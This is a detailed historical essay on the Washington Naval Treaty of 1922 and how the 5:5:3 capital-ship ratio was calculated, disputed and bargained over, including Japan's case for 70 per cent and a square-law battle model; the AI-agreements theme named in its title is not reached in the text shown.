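# The 5:5:3 capital-ship ratio in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and fixed unequal limits as a model for AI agreements

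## What did the treaty limit, and why did three navies want limits?

The Washington Naval Treaty, also called the Five-Power Treaty, limited the battleship and battlecruiser fleets of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. The five powers signed it on 6 February 1922, at the end of a conference that the American government had called in Washington, and it stayed in force until 31 December 1936. Its best-known provision allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each of these ships and Japan 315,000 tons, a ratio of 5:5:3, once all three had replaced their old ships.

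### Capital ships and their tonnage

Naval officers called battleships and battlecruisers "capital ships". These were the largest warships and carried the heaviest guns. A battlecruiser gave up some of a battleship's armour for speed. Salmond (1922), New Zealand's delegate, noted in his report *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* that the French text of the treaty kept an older term, "ship of the line".

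That usage was too loose for a treaty, since a navy could have built a very large cruiser and denied that it was a battlecruiser. The text in Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), therefore defines a capital ship built after the treaty as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaces more than 10,000 tons or carries a gun with a calibre (bore width) above 8 inches. A 9,000-ton ship with a single 9-inch gun would have counted as a capital ship and used up part of its owner's allowance. The treaty named the seventy existing ships that the five powers could keep, so those ships needed no such test.

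The treaty measured ships in tons of displacement, with a ton equal to 2,240 pounds. Displacement is the weight of the water a ship pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship. A ship weighs more with full tanks than with empty ones, so the negotiators had to specify how it was loaded. They defined "standard displacement" as the weight of the ship complete and ready for sea, with crew, guns, ammunition, provisions and drinking water aboard, but without fuel or reserve feed water (spare water for the boilers). Because fuel did not count, a navy with an ocean to cross could carry the oil it needed without using up any of its tonnage limit.

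Countries measured ship tonnage differently. A December 1921 cable in *Smaller Navies*, from New Zealand's digital newspaper archive Papers Past, put two planned British ships at 35,000 tons by British measurement and 37,000 by American. Under the treaty, completed ships kept their old national ratings, so the tonnages in its lists of retained ships are not strictly comparable.

Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, told the conference that his naval experts thought capital-ship tonnage a fair measure of a navy's relative strength, and that smaller ships should stand in some reasonable proportion to it. In a telegram to Tokyo, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan* (U.S. State Department), he added that as far as he knew nobody contested the measure. It was also convenient because capital ships were few, and the treaty's replacement rules allowed three years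 between laying a new ship's keel and retiring the old ship, which gave rivals time to notice the new one.

Faith in the battleship itself was less widespread. The Dominion's *The British Naval Programme* (1921) reported that Leo Amery of the British Admiralty called the capital ship "the kernel and pivot of naval warfare". Admiral Sir Percy Scott thought building more of them was "insane policy", in an interview preserved by Papers Past, while another admiral in the same article accepted their tonnage as a sound basis for discussion. Salmond complained that the treaty held back the battleship but left aircraft, perhaps its most formidable enemy, free to develop.

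### The building programmes of 1921

The American programme was the largest. The act that President Woodrow Wilson signed on 29 August 1916 provided for ten battleships and six battlecruisers. By November 1921 the yards had finished one battleship. The other fifteen ships were under construction, some of them more than 80 per cent complete, and the government had already spent over $330 million on them, according to the President's and Secretary of State's opening speeches, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921). The fifteen would have totalled 618,000 tons, more than the whole battle fleet that Britain later kept under the treaty. According to a newspaper forecast in Papers Past, by 1924 the United States would have eighteen capital ships designed after the Battle of Jutland (1916), the only major clash of battle fleets in the First World War, while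 Britain would have one, the battlecruiser *Hood*.

Japan responded with a plan for an "eight-eight" fleet of eight modern battleships and eight battlecruisers. According to Hughes's proposal, one battleship, the *Nagato*, was in service, seven more ships were under construction or had material assembled for them, and the remaining eight were only planned. Japan's naval budget had already risen from about ¥85 million in 1915 to about ¥484 million in 1921, almost a third of the national budget, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. The Auckland Star's *Japan's Big Fleet* (1921) reported that in March 1921 the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed a budget that gave half the national revenue to armaments for the army and navy.

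Britain had the strongest navy in 1918, but its ships were ageing. The Admiralty planned four battlecruisers for 1921, totalling 172,000 tons, and meant to build battleships after them. The American proposal called the battlecruisers the "new *Hoods*". In Parliament, the former prime minister H. H. Asquith questioned whether Britain should commit to the four ships at that time.

In 1924–25, with the treaty in force, the navy took about 7 per cent of British national expenditure and about 15 per cent of Japanese, the First Lord of the Admiralty told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1925). A member reasonably asked whether the comparison was misleading, since interest on Britain's large national debt raised its total expenditure and so reduced the navy's share.

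### Why the three governments wanted to stop

The United States could best afford to keep building, but Congress was reluctant to pay. Senator William Borah had helped to defeat American entry into the League of Nations, and he wanted to show that staying out did not have to mean more armaments. He introduced a resolution calling on the president to invite Britain and Japan to a conference on cutting naval building. Congress adopted it overwhelmingly, which, in the judgement of The National Interest, forced President Warren Harding to act. Alexander's *The U.S. Stops the March to War* also records objections in Congress to the programme's immense cost, and the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* notes the argument that the money would do more good at home. Congress might therefore never have paid to finish the fleet that alarmed London and Tokyo, but with fifteen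 hulls in the yards, neither government could safely count on that.

British leaders disliked the idea of equality with the American navy, and Admiral David Beatty, the Royal Navy's professional head, had vowed never to surrender supremacy at sea. But Britain could hardly afford to maintain it. Gross domestic product fell by 9.7 per cent in 1921, and newspapers that had usually supported the navy now attacked spending on battleships. In cabinet-level talks in December 1920, the prime minister, David Lloyd George, warned that in a race Britain would be "up against the greatest resources in the world". He also feared that the Americans might retaliate by demanding harsh repayment terms for Britain's war debt. By Alexander's account, the Admiralty announced in the spring of 1921 that it would accept parity with the United States, months before Hughes made his offer.

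In Japan, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, argued for stopping the building programme he had won approval for. He said that national wealth had not grown in proportion to naval spending: "I am at my wit's end." The economy shrank by an estimated 8 per cent or more in 1921, and the government was seeking loans from Wall Street. Takahashi Korekiyo, the finance minister who became prime minister that year, wanted the money for infrastructure and schools. Katō also had a strategic reason. The National Interest quotes him as saying that avoiding war with America by diplomacy "constitutes the essence of national defense". If a race would only widen the gap between the two fleets, a limit on both could leave Japan safer than a larger navy would.

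### The Anglo-Japanese Alliance

Britain's alliance with Japan was another obstacle to American acceptance of any ratio. The two countries had been allies since 1902, and the latest renewal of their treaty was about to run out. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, Americans feared that a quarrel with Japan in East Asia could bring war with both countries. At 5:5:3, Britain and Japan together would have had eight tons of capital ships for every five American tons.

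The British Empire debated whether to renew the Anglo-Japanese alliance at its conference in London in June 1921. Arthur Meighen, the prime minister of Canada, opposed renewal because, he said, no vital interest of the Empire was at stake. William Morris Hughes, the Australian prime minister, replied that Canada was in effect refusing to sign unless America approved. Supporters said the alliance could never be used against the United States because war with America was unthinkable. A cable from Washington in Papers Past's *Anglo-Japanese Alliance* reported that the American government was not pleased about the possible renewal. At the Washington Conference, a looser treaty among four powers replaced the alliance.

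### The delegates and the limits they agreed

Three men did most of the bargaining over the ratio. Hughes led the American delegation and presided over the conference. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, led the British. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, spoke for Japan. His chief naval adviser in Washington was Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji (no relation), the head of the Naval Staff College, who wanted a fleet 70 per cent the size of the American one and opposed settling for 60. Nakatani (2021), in *Washington Conference 1921-1922*, an entry in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, describes how Katō Tomosaburō silenced his officers' protests by pointing to relations with the United States and the state of the national finances.

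The treaty set these main limits:

| | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships kept in 1922 | 18 | 22 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Their tonnage | 500,650 | 580,450 | 301,320 | 221,170 (metric) | 182,800 (metric) |
| Ceiling after replacement, tons | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Largest new capital ship, tons | 35,000 | 35,000 | 35,000 | 35,000 | 35,000 |
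| Largest gun, inches | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Next new capital ship | 1931, after finishing two | 1931, after building two | 1931 | 1927 | 1927 |
| All aircraft carriers, tons | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

The ceiling after replacement is the only capital-ship tonnage in an exact 5:5:3 ratio, and the carrier allowances follow the same ratio. Salmond expected the three battle fleets to reach the capital-ship ceiling in 1942, with fifteen ships each for the United States and Britain and nine for Japan.

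Hughes left France and Italy out of his opening plan because the war had disrupted their shipbuilding, and he told the French ambassador that the United States, Britain and Japan had to settle their ratio first. France then accepted a limit of 175,000 tons in December 1921, for capital ships only, and Italy received the same limit. This gave each of them 1.75 in the ratio, with Hughes's first American ceiling of 500,000 tons counted as 5. The 1.75 figure remained in use even though 175,000 tons comes to 1.67 when measured against the final ceiling of 525,000 tons.

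Owners had to dispose of capital ships outside the lists, apart from a few that the treaty let them convert to other uses. Within six months of the treaty's entry into force, they had to make each condemned ship unfit for war by removing its guns, ammunition, fire-control instruments and other essentials. Within eighteen months, they had to sink it, break it up or turn it into a target. The treaty also kept owners from evading the limits by rebuilding the ships they retained. They could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines, but Britain, the United States and Japan could not fit bigger guns. Article XIX froze fortifications on many Pacific islands.

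The treaty placed few limits on auxiliary ships (cruisers, destroyers and submarines). Hughes had proposed total tonnages for them in the same 5:5:3 proportion. Britain wanted to abolish the submarine, and when that failed, its delegates refused any limit on the number of ships that hunted submarines. According to Salmond, they refused because nine or ten German submarines near the British coasts had tied down some three thousand anti-submarine craft. France would not accept the capital-ship proportion for lighter vessels. The treaty limited the size and guns of each auxiliary ship, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns for a cruiser, but not how many a navy could build.

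The treaty provided for no inspectors. Each power had to tell the others when it authorised, laid down and completed a new capital ship or carrier, and give the ship's displacement and main dimensions. Otherwise, the signatories relied on what they could see or find out for themselves.

### Timeline, 1921–1936

- **May 1921:** The Senate passes Borah's resolution for a naval conference.
- **12 November 1921:** The Washington Conference opens, and Hughes presents the American plan.
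- **15 December 1921:** Hughes announces that the United States, Britain and Japan have agreed on 5:5:3, as Papers Past records.
- **6 February 1922:** The five powers sign the treaty.
- **17 August 1923:** They deposit their ratifications, and the treaty takes effect.
- **1927:** A conference at Geneva fails to agree on limits for cruisers.
- **22 April 1930:** The London Naval Treaty extends limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines and prolongs the pause in building capital ships.
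- **29 December 1934:** Japan gives the two years' notice that ends the Washington treaty.
- **15 January 1936:** Japan walks out of a second London conference.
- **31 December 1936:** The treaty expires.

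## How was Japan's 60 per cent calculated, and why did its navy want 70?

Hughes presented 5:5:3 as a measurement of the fleets the three navies had built or were building in November 1921. The Japanese navy had settled on 70 per cent long before, by working out how strong it would have to be to beat an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific. The two sides were measuring different things, so a more exact count of ships could not have settled the dispute.

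### The American count

Hughes told the conference on 12 November that his government had applied four principles:

- The powers should abandon all their capital-ship building programmes.
- They should also scrap some of their older ships.
- The plan should "in general" have regard to the existing naval strength of each power.
- Capital-ship tonnage should measure the strength of a navy, and each navy should have auxiliary ships in proportion to it.

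The ratio was based on each navy's existing strength. Hughes defended this rule in his speech, printed in the Senate document *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), arguing that one nation is as free to compete as another. If one government claimed a larger share than it already had, its rivals could do the same, and the race would start again. Using existing strength meant the conference did not have to judge between such claims.

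Hughes went further in a telegram to the American ambassador in Tokyo later that month. The press had just carried a statement, attributed to Katō Tomosaburō, that Japan should have "slightly greater than 60 percent". Hughes told the ambassador to do his utmost to stop the Japanese government from insisting on a change. According to the text published by the U.S. State Department, he wrote that Washington had "not selected a ratio for Japan" but had used existing strength. He added that a strict count would have come "nearer 10–5 than 10–6", and that he had suggested 10:6 "to be very liberal".

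Those two claims are hard to reconcile. If the count came out near 50 per cent, somebody in Washington chose to raise it to 60, and the Americans had selected a ratio after all, though a generous one by their own count. The plan for auxiliary ships had even less to do with measurement, because Hughes applied the battleship ratio to them without counting what the three navies had. It proposed 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers each for the United States and Britain and 270,000 for Japan. For submarines, the figures were 90,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 54,000 for Japan. A navy below its allowance could build up to it.

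Even for battleships, the result depended on how the Americans counted unfinished ships. *The Naval Ratio*, an Australian Press Association cable of 19 November, explains that a ship 50 per cent complete counted as half her size, so a 40,000-ton battleship at that stage would add 20,000 tons to her owner's strength. The Americans had a fair reason for this, because they were offering to scrap the fifteen ships they still had under construction and would have received no credit for them if only finished ships counted. But the method also gave weight to ships that could not yet fight.

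The tonnages in Hughes's plan and the treaty show how much the method mattered. The fifteen unfinished American ships would have come to 618,000 tons. Japan's unfinished ships came to about 255,000 tons, excluding the new battleship *Mutsu*, which the Japanese said was already in service. The plan also called for scrapping older ships, 227,740 tons in the American fleet and 159,828 in the Japanese. For simplicity, the calculation below assumes that every unfinished ship was half complete.

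| Ships counted | United States, tons | Japan, tons | Japan's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships later kept under the treaty | 500,650 | 301,320 | 60% |
| The same, plus half the unfinished tonnage | 809,650 | about 429,000 | 53% |
| All finished ships, old and new | 728,390 | about 482,000 | 66% |
| The same, plus half the unfinished tonnage | 1,037,390 | about 610,000 | 59% |

The Japanese figures for all finished ships include roughly 21,000 tons for the *Settsu*, an older battleship. Hughes would have let Japan keep it, but the final treaty did not.

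Leaving out unfinished ships raises Japan's share by about seven percentage points, whether or not the old ships are counted. Including the old ships raises it by about another six, though many were obsolete and would have added little in battle. Hughes's "nearer 10–5" is therefore a plausible result of counting only modern ships and giving credit for unfinished ones. Nobody could have checked it from his plan, because he did not state how complete each ship was. He gave only a rough range for the American ships, and two of the Japanese ships had no keel yet.

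The same method helped the United States against Britain. The American ships on the treaty's lists came to 86 per cent of the British tonnage. The Americans could claim equality on the basis of existing strength only because they had so much tonnage under construction, while Britain had not yet laid down its four new battlecruisers.

None of these counts brings Japan to 70 per cent. In *Memorandum of Conversation* (1936), Pell, a State Department official, recorded part of the minutes of Katō Tomosaburō's meeting with Hughes and Balfour on 2 December 1921. Katō said that the 10:10:7 ratio his experts supported "had, as a matter of fact, been worked out some time ago in Tokio", and that the Japanese government and parliament stood behind it. He believed in 70 per cent himself but did not want to argue the technical issues, because he thought doing so would lead nowhere. The passage gives no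 tonnages for the experts' ratio. If the experts had worked it out "some time ago", it cannot have been a reply to Hughes's count.

### Existing strength, national need and equal security

Existing strength was a practical basis for an agreement because ships are large and hard to hide. Once the negotiators had fixed a date and a rule for unfinished hulls, little was left to dispute. But measuring by existing strength rewarded whichever country had laid down the most tonnage by that date. A navy that had started later, or whose country was still growing, would be held to its level on that date. The United States had the largest programme under construction, so this approach suited it well.

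In public, the Japanese delegation argued from national need. In the statement attributed to him, Katō asked for a little more than 60 per cent "because of her geographical position", and added that Japan might want to come close to the larger navies in ships of a "strictly defensive character". President Harding had seemed to invite this kind of argument when he said in his opening address, printed in the Senate document of 1921, "It is but just to recognize varying needs and peculiar positions."

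Hughes rejected this argument. He told his ambassador that a higher ratio based on "general assumptions of national needs" would mean a return to competitive building and would virtually reject the whole plan. His objection was reasonable, because every government judges its own needs. Britain could have cited an empire spread over several oceans, or the United States its two long coastlines, to claim more ships. But the United States could easily rule out arguments about need, because the count already gave it the answer it wanted.

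The Japanese navy's case was closer to equal security, the idea that each fleet should be strong enough to defend its home waters but too weak to attack the other's. Distance helps the defender, so two fleets can be unequal in size and still leave both countries equally safe. Japanese officers could therefore ask for seven ships to America's ten and call it a minimum for defence. The historian Sadao Asada, in Goldstein and Maurer (1994), *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, quotes the navy's description of the 70 per cent fleet as "a strength insufficient to attack and adequate for defense". Equal security is an attractive standard because it deals with what governments worry about, which is what fleets can do to each other, but to apply it the negotiators would have had to agree on how a future war would go.

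Officers in other navies also wanted to size their fleets for the war they thought likely. Ernest May notes in the foreword to the same book that military and naval officers criticised the Washington treaties from the beginning because they thought forces should match potential threats rather than fixed levels set for financial and political reasons.

The two Katōs disagreed about how to set the ratio as well as what it should be. Katō Kanji held that Japan, as a sovereign nation, was entitled to a fleet as large as the American one, so 70 per cent was already a concession. Katō Tomosaburō started from what the country could afford. In February 1919 he had told a budget subcommittee of the Diet that Japan was not up to a contest with the United States. He wanted Japan to have a peacetime navy "commensurate with its national strength", and by that standard 60 per cent was a good offer.

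### Where the 70 per cent demand came from

*Akiyama Saneyuki and Japanese Naval Doctrine* traces Japan's naval doctrine to three instructors at the Naval Staff College in Tokyo: Satō Tetsutarō, Akiyama Saneyuki and Suzuki Kantarō. Between 1900 and 1912 they developed principles suited to Japan's geography and drawn from the battles of the 1904–05 war with Russia. The popular history site Weapons and Warfare credits Satō with the 70 per cent figure, which is plausible but needs better evidence.

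According to Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer, the 70 per cent ratio became one of the navy's three basic guidelines in the period leading up to the Imperial National Defence Policy of 1907. The others were the eight-eight fleet and the choice of the United States as "hypothetical enemy". At first the navy used this enemy mainly to ask for money, by comparing itself with the strongest fleet it might conceivably meet. By 1918 more officers took the idea literally. Japan and the United States had quarrelled over China and Siberia, and the movement against Japanese immigrants in California had revived.

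Japan's navy argued for 70 per cent because, to defeat Japan, the American fleet would have to cross to the western Pacific and cut the sea routes on which Japan depended. The crossing would wear its machinery, run down its fuel, force it to leave some ships behind for repair, and give submarines and torpedo boats time to attack it. Japanese planners therefore assumed that the attacker would need at least 50 per cent more strength than the defender.

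A 50 per cent margin means three attacking ships for every two defending ones, so the defender needs about 67 per cent of the attacker's strength. With 70 per cent, Japan would face an American fleet 43 per cent larger than its own, just under the margin the attacker needed, whereas with 60 per cent the American fleet would be 67 per cent larger, well over that margin. Japanese officers came to see those ten percentage points as the difference between victory and defeat.

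They also had reason to think that American officers agreed. In October 1920 Tokyo obtained a confidential plan by three American naval planners for an offensive across the Pacific. From this and other intelligence, the Japanese Naval General Staff concluded that the American navy believed it needed at least a three-to-two superiority, the same margin. Katō Kanji remarked that two navies working from the same premises and reliable data were bound to reach the same answer. He thought this explained why the Americans insisted on 60 per cent and the Japanese on 70. The 60 per cent figure that Hughes had derived from a count of existing ships also suited an American offensive.

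### The square law

A simple model of battle explains why a small change in the ratio could seem so important. During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester set out what people now call the square law. Suppose that two fleets, with *A* and *B* ships of equal quality, fight until one side has none left, and that every ship can fire at any enemy ship. Each fleet then loses ships at a rate proportional to the number of enemy ships still firing:

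*dA/dt* = −*kB* and *dB/dt* = −*kA*

Multiplying the first equation by *A* and the second by *B* makes their right-hand sides equal, so *A*² − *B*² stays constant throughout the battle. The larger fleet wins and has √(*A*² − *B*²) ships left at the end.

A fleet with twice as many ships fires twice as many shells, and each of its ships receives half as much fire, so fighting power grows with the square of the number of ships. If the American fleet counts as 1, a Japanese fleet of 0.6 has a fighting power of 0.6², or 0.36, and a fleet of 0.7 has 0.7², or 0.49. Moving from 0.6 to 0.7 gives Japan a sixth more ships and over a third more fighting power.

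Either fleet would still lose to the whole American navy, so Japan could hope to win only if the Americans lost ships during the crossing. If an American fleet of 10 ships lost 30 per cent on the way, it would arrive with 7. It would then be evenly matched against 7 Japanese ships, with fighting power of 49 to 49, but against 6 it would have an advantage of 49 to 36 and win with about 3.6 ships left (√13).

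The 30 per cent is only an illustration. The Japanese rule that an attacker needed a 50 per cent margin corresponds to a loss of one-third, because 15 ships must shrink to 10 before they meet 10 defenders on equal terms. Changing the loss changes the result:

| American loss on the way | Ships that arrive, of 10 | Against 7 Japanese ships | Against 6 Japanese ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | United States wins, 3.9 left | United States wins, 5.3 left |
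| 30% | 7 | Even | United States wins, 3.6 left |
| 33% | 6.7 | Japan wins, 2.1 left | United States wins, 2.9 left |
| 40% | 6 | Japan wins, 3.6 left | Even |
| 50% | 5 | Japan wins, 4.9 left | Japan wins, 3.3 left |

In this model, the choice between 60 and 70 per cent decides who wins only if the American fleet loses between 30 and 40 per cent of its strength before the battle. With smaller losses the Americans beat either Japanese fleet, and with larger ones they lose to either. The planners assumed a loss of one-third, which is inside this narrow range. That explains why they cared so much about the ten points, but a modest error in their estimate would have made the ten points much less important.

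### How good were the assumptions?

A fleet does lose strength as it moves away from its bases, and the American planners thought so too, but the figure of 70 per cent was more precise than the evidence supported. Asada reports in Goldstein and Maurer that war games and manoeuvres in the Pacific reinforced the belief in 70 per cent until it became a consensus, "even an obsession". But the results of a war game depend on its rules for losses, and no navy had ever fought its way across the Pacific against a modern fleet, so there was no such campaign to check those rules against.

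The nearest precedent was the Battle of Tsushima in 1905, when the Japanese navy destroyed a Russian fleet that had sailed from the Baltic. Japanese plans of 1918 called for a decisive battle on the same pattern, but Tsushima was only one battle, against a badly prepared enemy. The American estimate was not an independent check either. Officers in both navies had learned their strategy from Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American writer who taught that command of the sea depended on defeating the enemy's main fleet, so they may have shared his mistakes.

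The demand for 70 per cent also assumed that the battle would come early. Katō Kanji argued that the United States could turn its industry to building warships once a war began, so Japan needed a large peacetime fleet and a quick victory. Yet under Japan's defence policy of 1918, the services were to prepare for a long war, and the Americans could choose when to sail. If they waited until their shipyards had produced a much larger fleet, Japan would lose much of the advantage that 70 per cent was supposed to secure.

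Bases mattered at least as much as the number of ships. An American fleet that could refuel and repair at Guam or in the Philippines would be in better condition to fight than one that had just sailed from Hawaii. Katō Tomosaburō thought the question of American bases was more crucial than haggling over the ratio. Asada judges that the treaty made an offensive across the Pacific infeasible for either navy. If he is right, 60 per cent together with the freeze on fortifications gave Japan much of the protection its navy had expected from 70.

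There is also reason to doubt that the 70 per cent fleet was purely defensive. In its 1918 plans, the Japanese navy planned to seize the American base on Luzon, in the Philippines, in the first phase of a war and then wait for the American fleet. Katō Kanji also complained that Hughes's proposal would deprive the navy of its "supremacy in the Far East". To Washington, a Japanese fleet that could defeat any relief expedition could also take and hold the Philippines.

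The square law assumes equal ships, clear visibility and a fight to the finish, so it does not account for a commander who withdraws when the battle goes badly. On the evidence they had, the planners could reasonably say that Japan needed fewer ships than the United States to be safe, but they could not know that 70 per cent was enough and 60 was not. A navy committee on arms limitation nevertheless told Katō Tomosaburō in a July 1921 paper that Japan "absolutely requires" 70 per cent or more. He ignored the paper because he wanted freedom to negotiate in Washington.

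### Retained and replacement tonnage

The final treaty did not give the three powers fleets in an exact ratio of 5:5:3. The lists of retained ships in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), the official British print, produce these figures:

| | United States | British Empire | Japan | Japan as a share of the US | Japan as a share of Britain |
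|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained at first, tons | 500,650 | 580,450 | 301,320 | 60.2% | 51.9% |
| After the permitted new ships, tons | 525,850 | 558,950 | 301,320 | 57.3% | 53.9% |
| Replacement ceiling, tons | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% | 60% |

Japan began with almost exactly 60 per cent of the American fleet's tonnage and about 52 per cent of the British fleet's. Britain had the most tonnage, but its 22 ships were smaller on average than those of the other two powers. Japan's were the largest, averaging about 30,000 tons against 28,000 for the American ships. Japan had 10 ships to America's 18, or 56 per cent. The square law therefore gives a worse result for Japan when applied to the number of ships than when applied to tonnage.

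The treaty then let the United States finish two more battleships of the *West Virginia* class if it scrapped two old ones. Britain could build two new ships if it scrapped four. Japan had no similar right, so its tonnage fell to about 57 per cent of the American total once the two American ships were complete. The new American total was 850 tons above the replacement ceiling, and the British total was almost 34,000 tons above it.

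Japan's list in the treaty is probably in ordinary treaty tons, although the online copy taken from Foreign Relations of the United States heads it "metric tons". A metric ton is slightly lighter, so 301,320 metric tons would be only about 296,600 treaty tons, and Japan's opening tonnage would drop from 60.2 to 59.2 per cent of the American total. The UK Foreign Office print heads Japan's list simply "Tonnage", as it does the American list, and uses the metric heading only for the French and Italian lists. The online copy also gives three French ships as 18,900 tons each, which does not add up to its own total for France. The Foreign Office print has 18,890, which does.

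The replacement ceilings were exactly 5:5:3, but they applied only to the fleets the three powers would have after replacing their old ships. The pause in building put off that replacement until the 1930s. For the rest of the 1920s, Japan's battle fleet was about 57 per cent the size of the American one by the treaty's figures.

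## How was the ratio bargained between November 1921 and February 1922?

Hughes gave the other delegations no warning of his plan. On 12 November 1921, at the opening session of the conference, he listed the capital ships that the United States would scrap, then those he wanted Britain and Japan to scrap. The American ships came to about 846,000 tons, counting the fifteen unfinished ones at their full designed size. He also asked for a ten-year halt to building new capital ships.

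### What surprise and publicity gained

The plan stayed secret because Hughes prepared it in Washington, where the conference met, and had no reason to cable his intentions to embassies abroad. Ferris (2016), in *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932*, a history issued by the US National Security Agency, notes that British codebreakers could read the main American diplomatic codes throughout the 1920s, but they had no cables about the plan to intercept. Balfour had to work out British policy in his seat while he waited to reply. The Japanese were no better prepared. Hattori (2021), in *The Washington Conference and East Asia, 1921-1922*, quotes the diary of Amō Eiji, a Japanese foreign ministry official, who called the proposal "a bolt out of the blue".

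Because his plan was a surprise, Hughes decided what the conference would argue about. The delegates had only his plan before them, complete with tonnages, and anyone who disliked part of it had to ask for a change. With notice, the British Admiralty could have prepared its own ratio, as the Japanese navy already had, and the delegates would have had several plans to compare.

Hughes made his proposal in public and offered to make the largest sacrifice, so a government that flatly refused would have had to tell its taxpayers that it preferred to keep paying for battleships. That would have been very hard to defend in Britain and Japan, where ministers were already looking for a way out of their building programmes.

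Publicity also constrained Hughes himself. He had publicly named particular ships for scrapping, including the new Japanese battleship *Mutsu*, which his plan treated as unfinished. A ship with a name and a crew was easier to defend in a newspaper than a percentage. Within a week the Japanese press insisted that the *Mutsu* was already in service, and she later caused nearly as much trouble in the negotiations as the ratio did.

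### Acceptance in principle

Katō Tomosaburō replied in public within days. According to The Spectator (1921), he praised the plan, accepted it in principle and said that Japan was ready to make sweeping reductions. He added that Japan had never claimed a navy equal to the British or American one, and so had never contemplated an offensive war. He reserved the right to suggest a few changes of detail about tonnage as a measure of naval strength. Aristide Briand, for France, and the Italian delegate also praised the plan.

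The formula suited Katō because it associated Japan with disarmament and committed him to cuts, but not to 60 per cent. The "changes of detail" turned out to include the ratio.

Japan did not accept the American calculations, so naval officers from the three countries met informally to go over them. Hughes described the result to the French ambassador on 5 December, in a memorandum published by the U.S. State Department. The officers had found no important difference over the figures, but they disagreed about whether to count ships under construction. Hughes insisted on counting them because he considered them "manifestly a part" of naval strength. Since there was nothing left to calculate, the officers stopped meeting and handed the question back to Hughes, Balfour and Katō.

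The talks predictably stalled over whether to count partly built ships, because that choice accounted for most of the difference between 60 and 70 per cent and no measurement could settle it. The deadlock helped in one way, by taking negotiation of the ratio away from officers whose professional duty was to hold out for more ships.

It also excluded France. René Viviani, one of the French delegates, wanted to join the talks because he feared that the three powers would settle on a principle that harmed France. Hughes refused to widen the talks, but he told the ambassador in the strictest confidence that other matters under discussion would please the French government, and that he hoped to say more within 48 hours. He probably meant the four-power treaty on the Pacific, which France was to sign and which would replace the Anglo-Japanese alliance.

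### Katō's difficulty

The private talks at the start of December are known mainly through their minutes. American officials returned to those minutes in 1936, when Britain proposed renewing the freeze on fortifications as a separate agreement. At a meeting in Washington, a State Department official named Dooman read long extracts aloud, and Pell copied them into his memorandum.

On 1 December Katō went to see Balfour alone and suggested that the powers stop fortifying their Pacific islands. Balfour was a sensible choice of go-between, since Britain was still Japan's ally. Katō also warned that army and navy officers at home would strongly oppose the American naval plan.

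Hughes answered the same day that military opinion tended to reach Congress and the newspapers in the United States too, and that Americans would probably refuse to "fetter themselves" over their own possessions. He distinguished between a naval base, which an enemy might regard as offensive, and guns that merely protected an island. He then proposed an idea he had not yet shown to the president or his fellow delegates. If either the United States or Japan wanted to fortify a place in the Pacific, it would have to notify the other, which could then end the whole naval agreement. If the American public insisted on fortifying Guam, for example, Japan could end the agreement and build as many ships as it liked.

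Under this scheme the United States could have fortified any island, but at the risk of losing the limit on the Japanese fleet. This was a poor bargain for Katō, because leaving the treaty would have meant re-entering a building race that he had told his own parliament Japan could not win. The scheme would also have made the treaty fragile, since a single vote in Congress for guns on Guam could have released all three navies. A plain promise not to fortify was better for Japan, and Katō kept asking for one.

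He met Hughes and Balfour together on 2 December. He said he still believed in 70 per cent, but he described his political position instead of defending the figure. If he conceded 60 per cent, he asked, "by what arguments could he justify it to his own people?" He warned that if he could not satisfy them, the ratio and the loss of the *Mutsu* would "rankle" in Japan and spoil the good feeling that a real settlement needed. He said he had thought it over for days and was in "the utmost difficulty and doubt", and he asked the other two for suggestions.

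He had some of his own. The four-power treaty would help him a great deal. He had also noticed that news of new fortifications on American islands always alarmed the Japanese. If the United States would agree not to add to its fortifications or naval bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii, Japan would leave certain islands of its own unfortified. Even then, he said, he would have "considerable difficulty" in accepting 60 per cent.

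Hughes replied that the United States could not go on making concessions after the sacrifices in his opening plan. He would not discuss the freeze by itself, but he might consider it if Japan accepted both the naval plan and the four-power treaty, and if all the parties to that treaty took on the same obligation.

So the freeze began as a Japanese request, and Hughes made it part of what he offered in return for Japan accepting 60 per cent. Dooman concluded in 1936 that the Japanese had "earnestly desired" it and that the United States had agreed largely as a concession to them. He had a reason to stress this, because he was arguing against making the same concession again without getting something in return, but the extracts he read support his conclusion.

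Some Americans suspected at the time that the freeze had been Japan's real aim. The April 1922 article *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (Teaching American History) dismisses the quarrel between 10:6 and 10:7 as "a cloud of dust" thrown up to hide that objective. Katō did care more about American bases than about the ratio. But the Japanese navy had demanded 70 per cent for more than a decade before the conference, and its experts in Washington argued for the figure until the talks broke down. Katō more likely saw a chance to trade a demand he did not expect to win for something valuable.

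### Tokyo gives way

Japan's civilian leaders were less attached to a 70 per cent ratio than its navy was. On 3 December Hughes cabled Warren, his ambassador in Tokyo, who went to see the foreign minister, Uchida Yasuya. Warren reported in *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State* that Uchida was keeping to a policy of "yielding on ratio" as part of a general agreement on the Pacific and the Far East, including fortifications.

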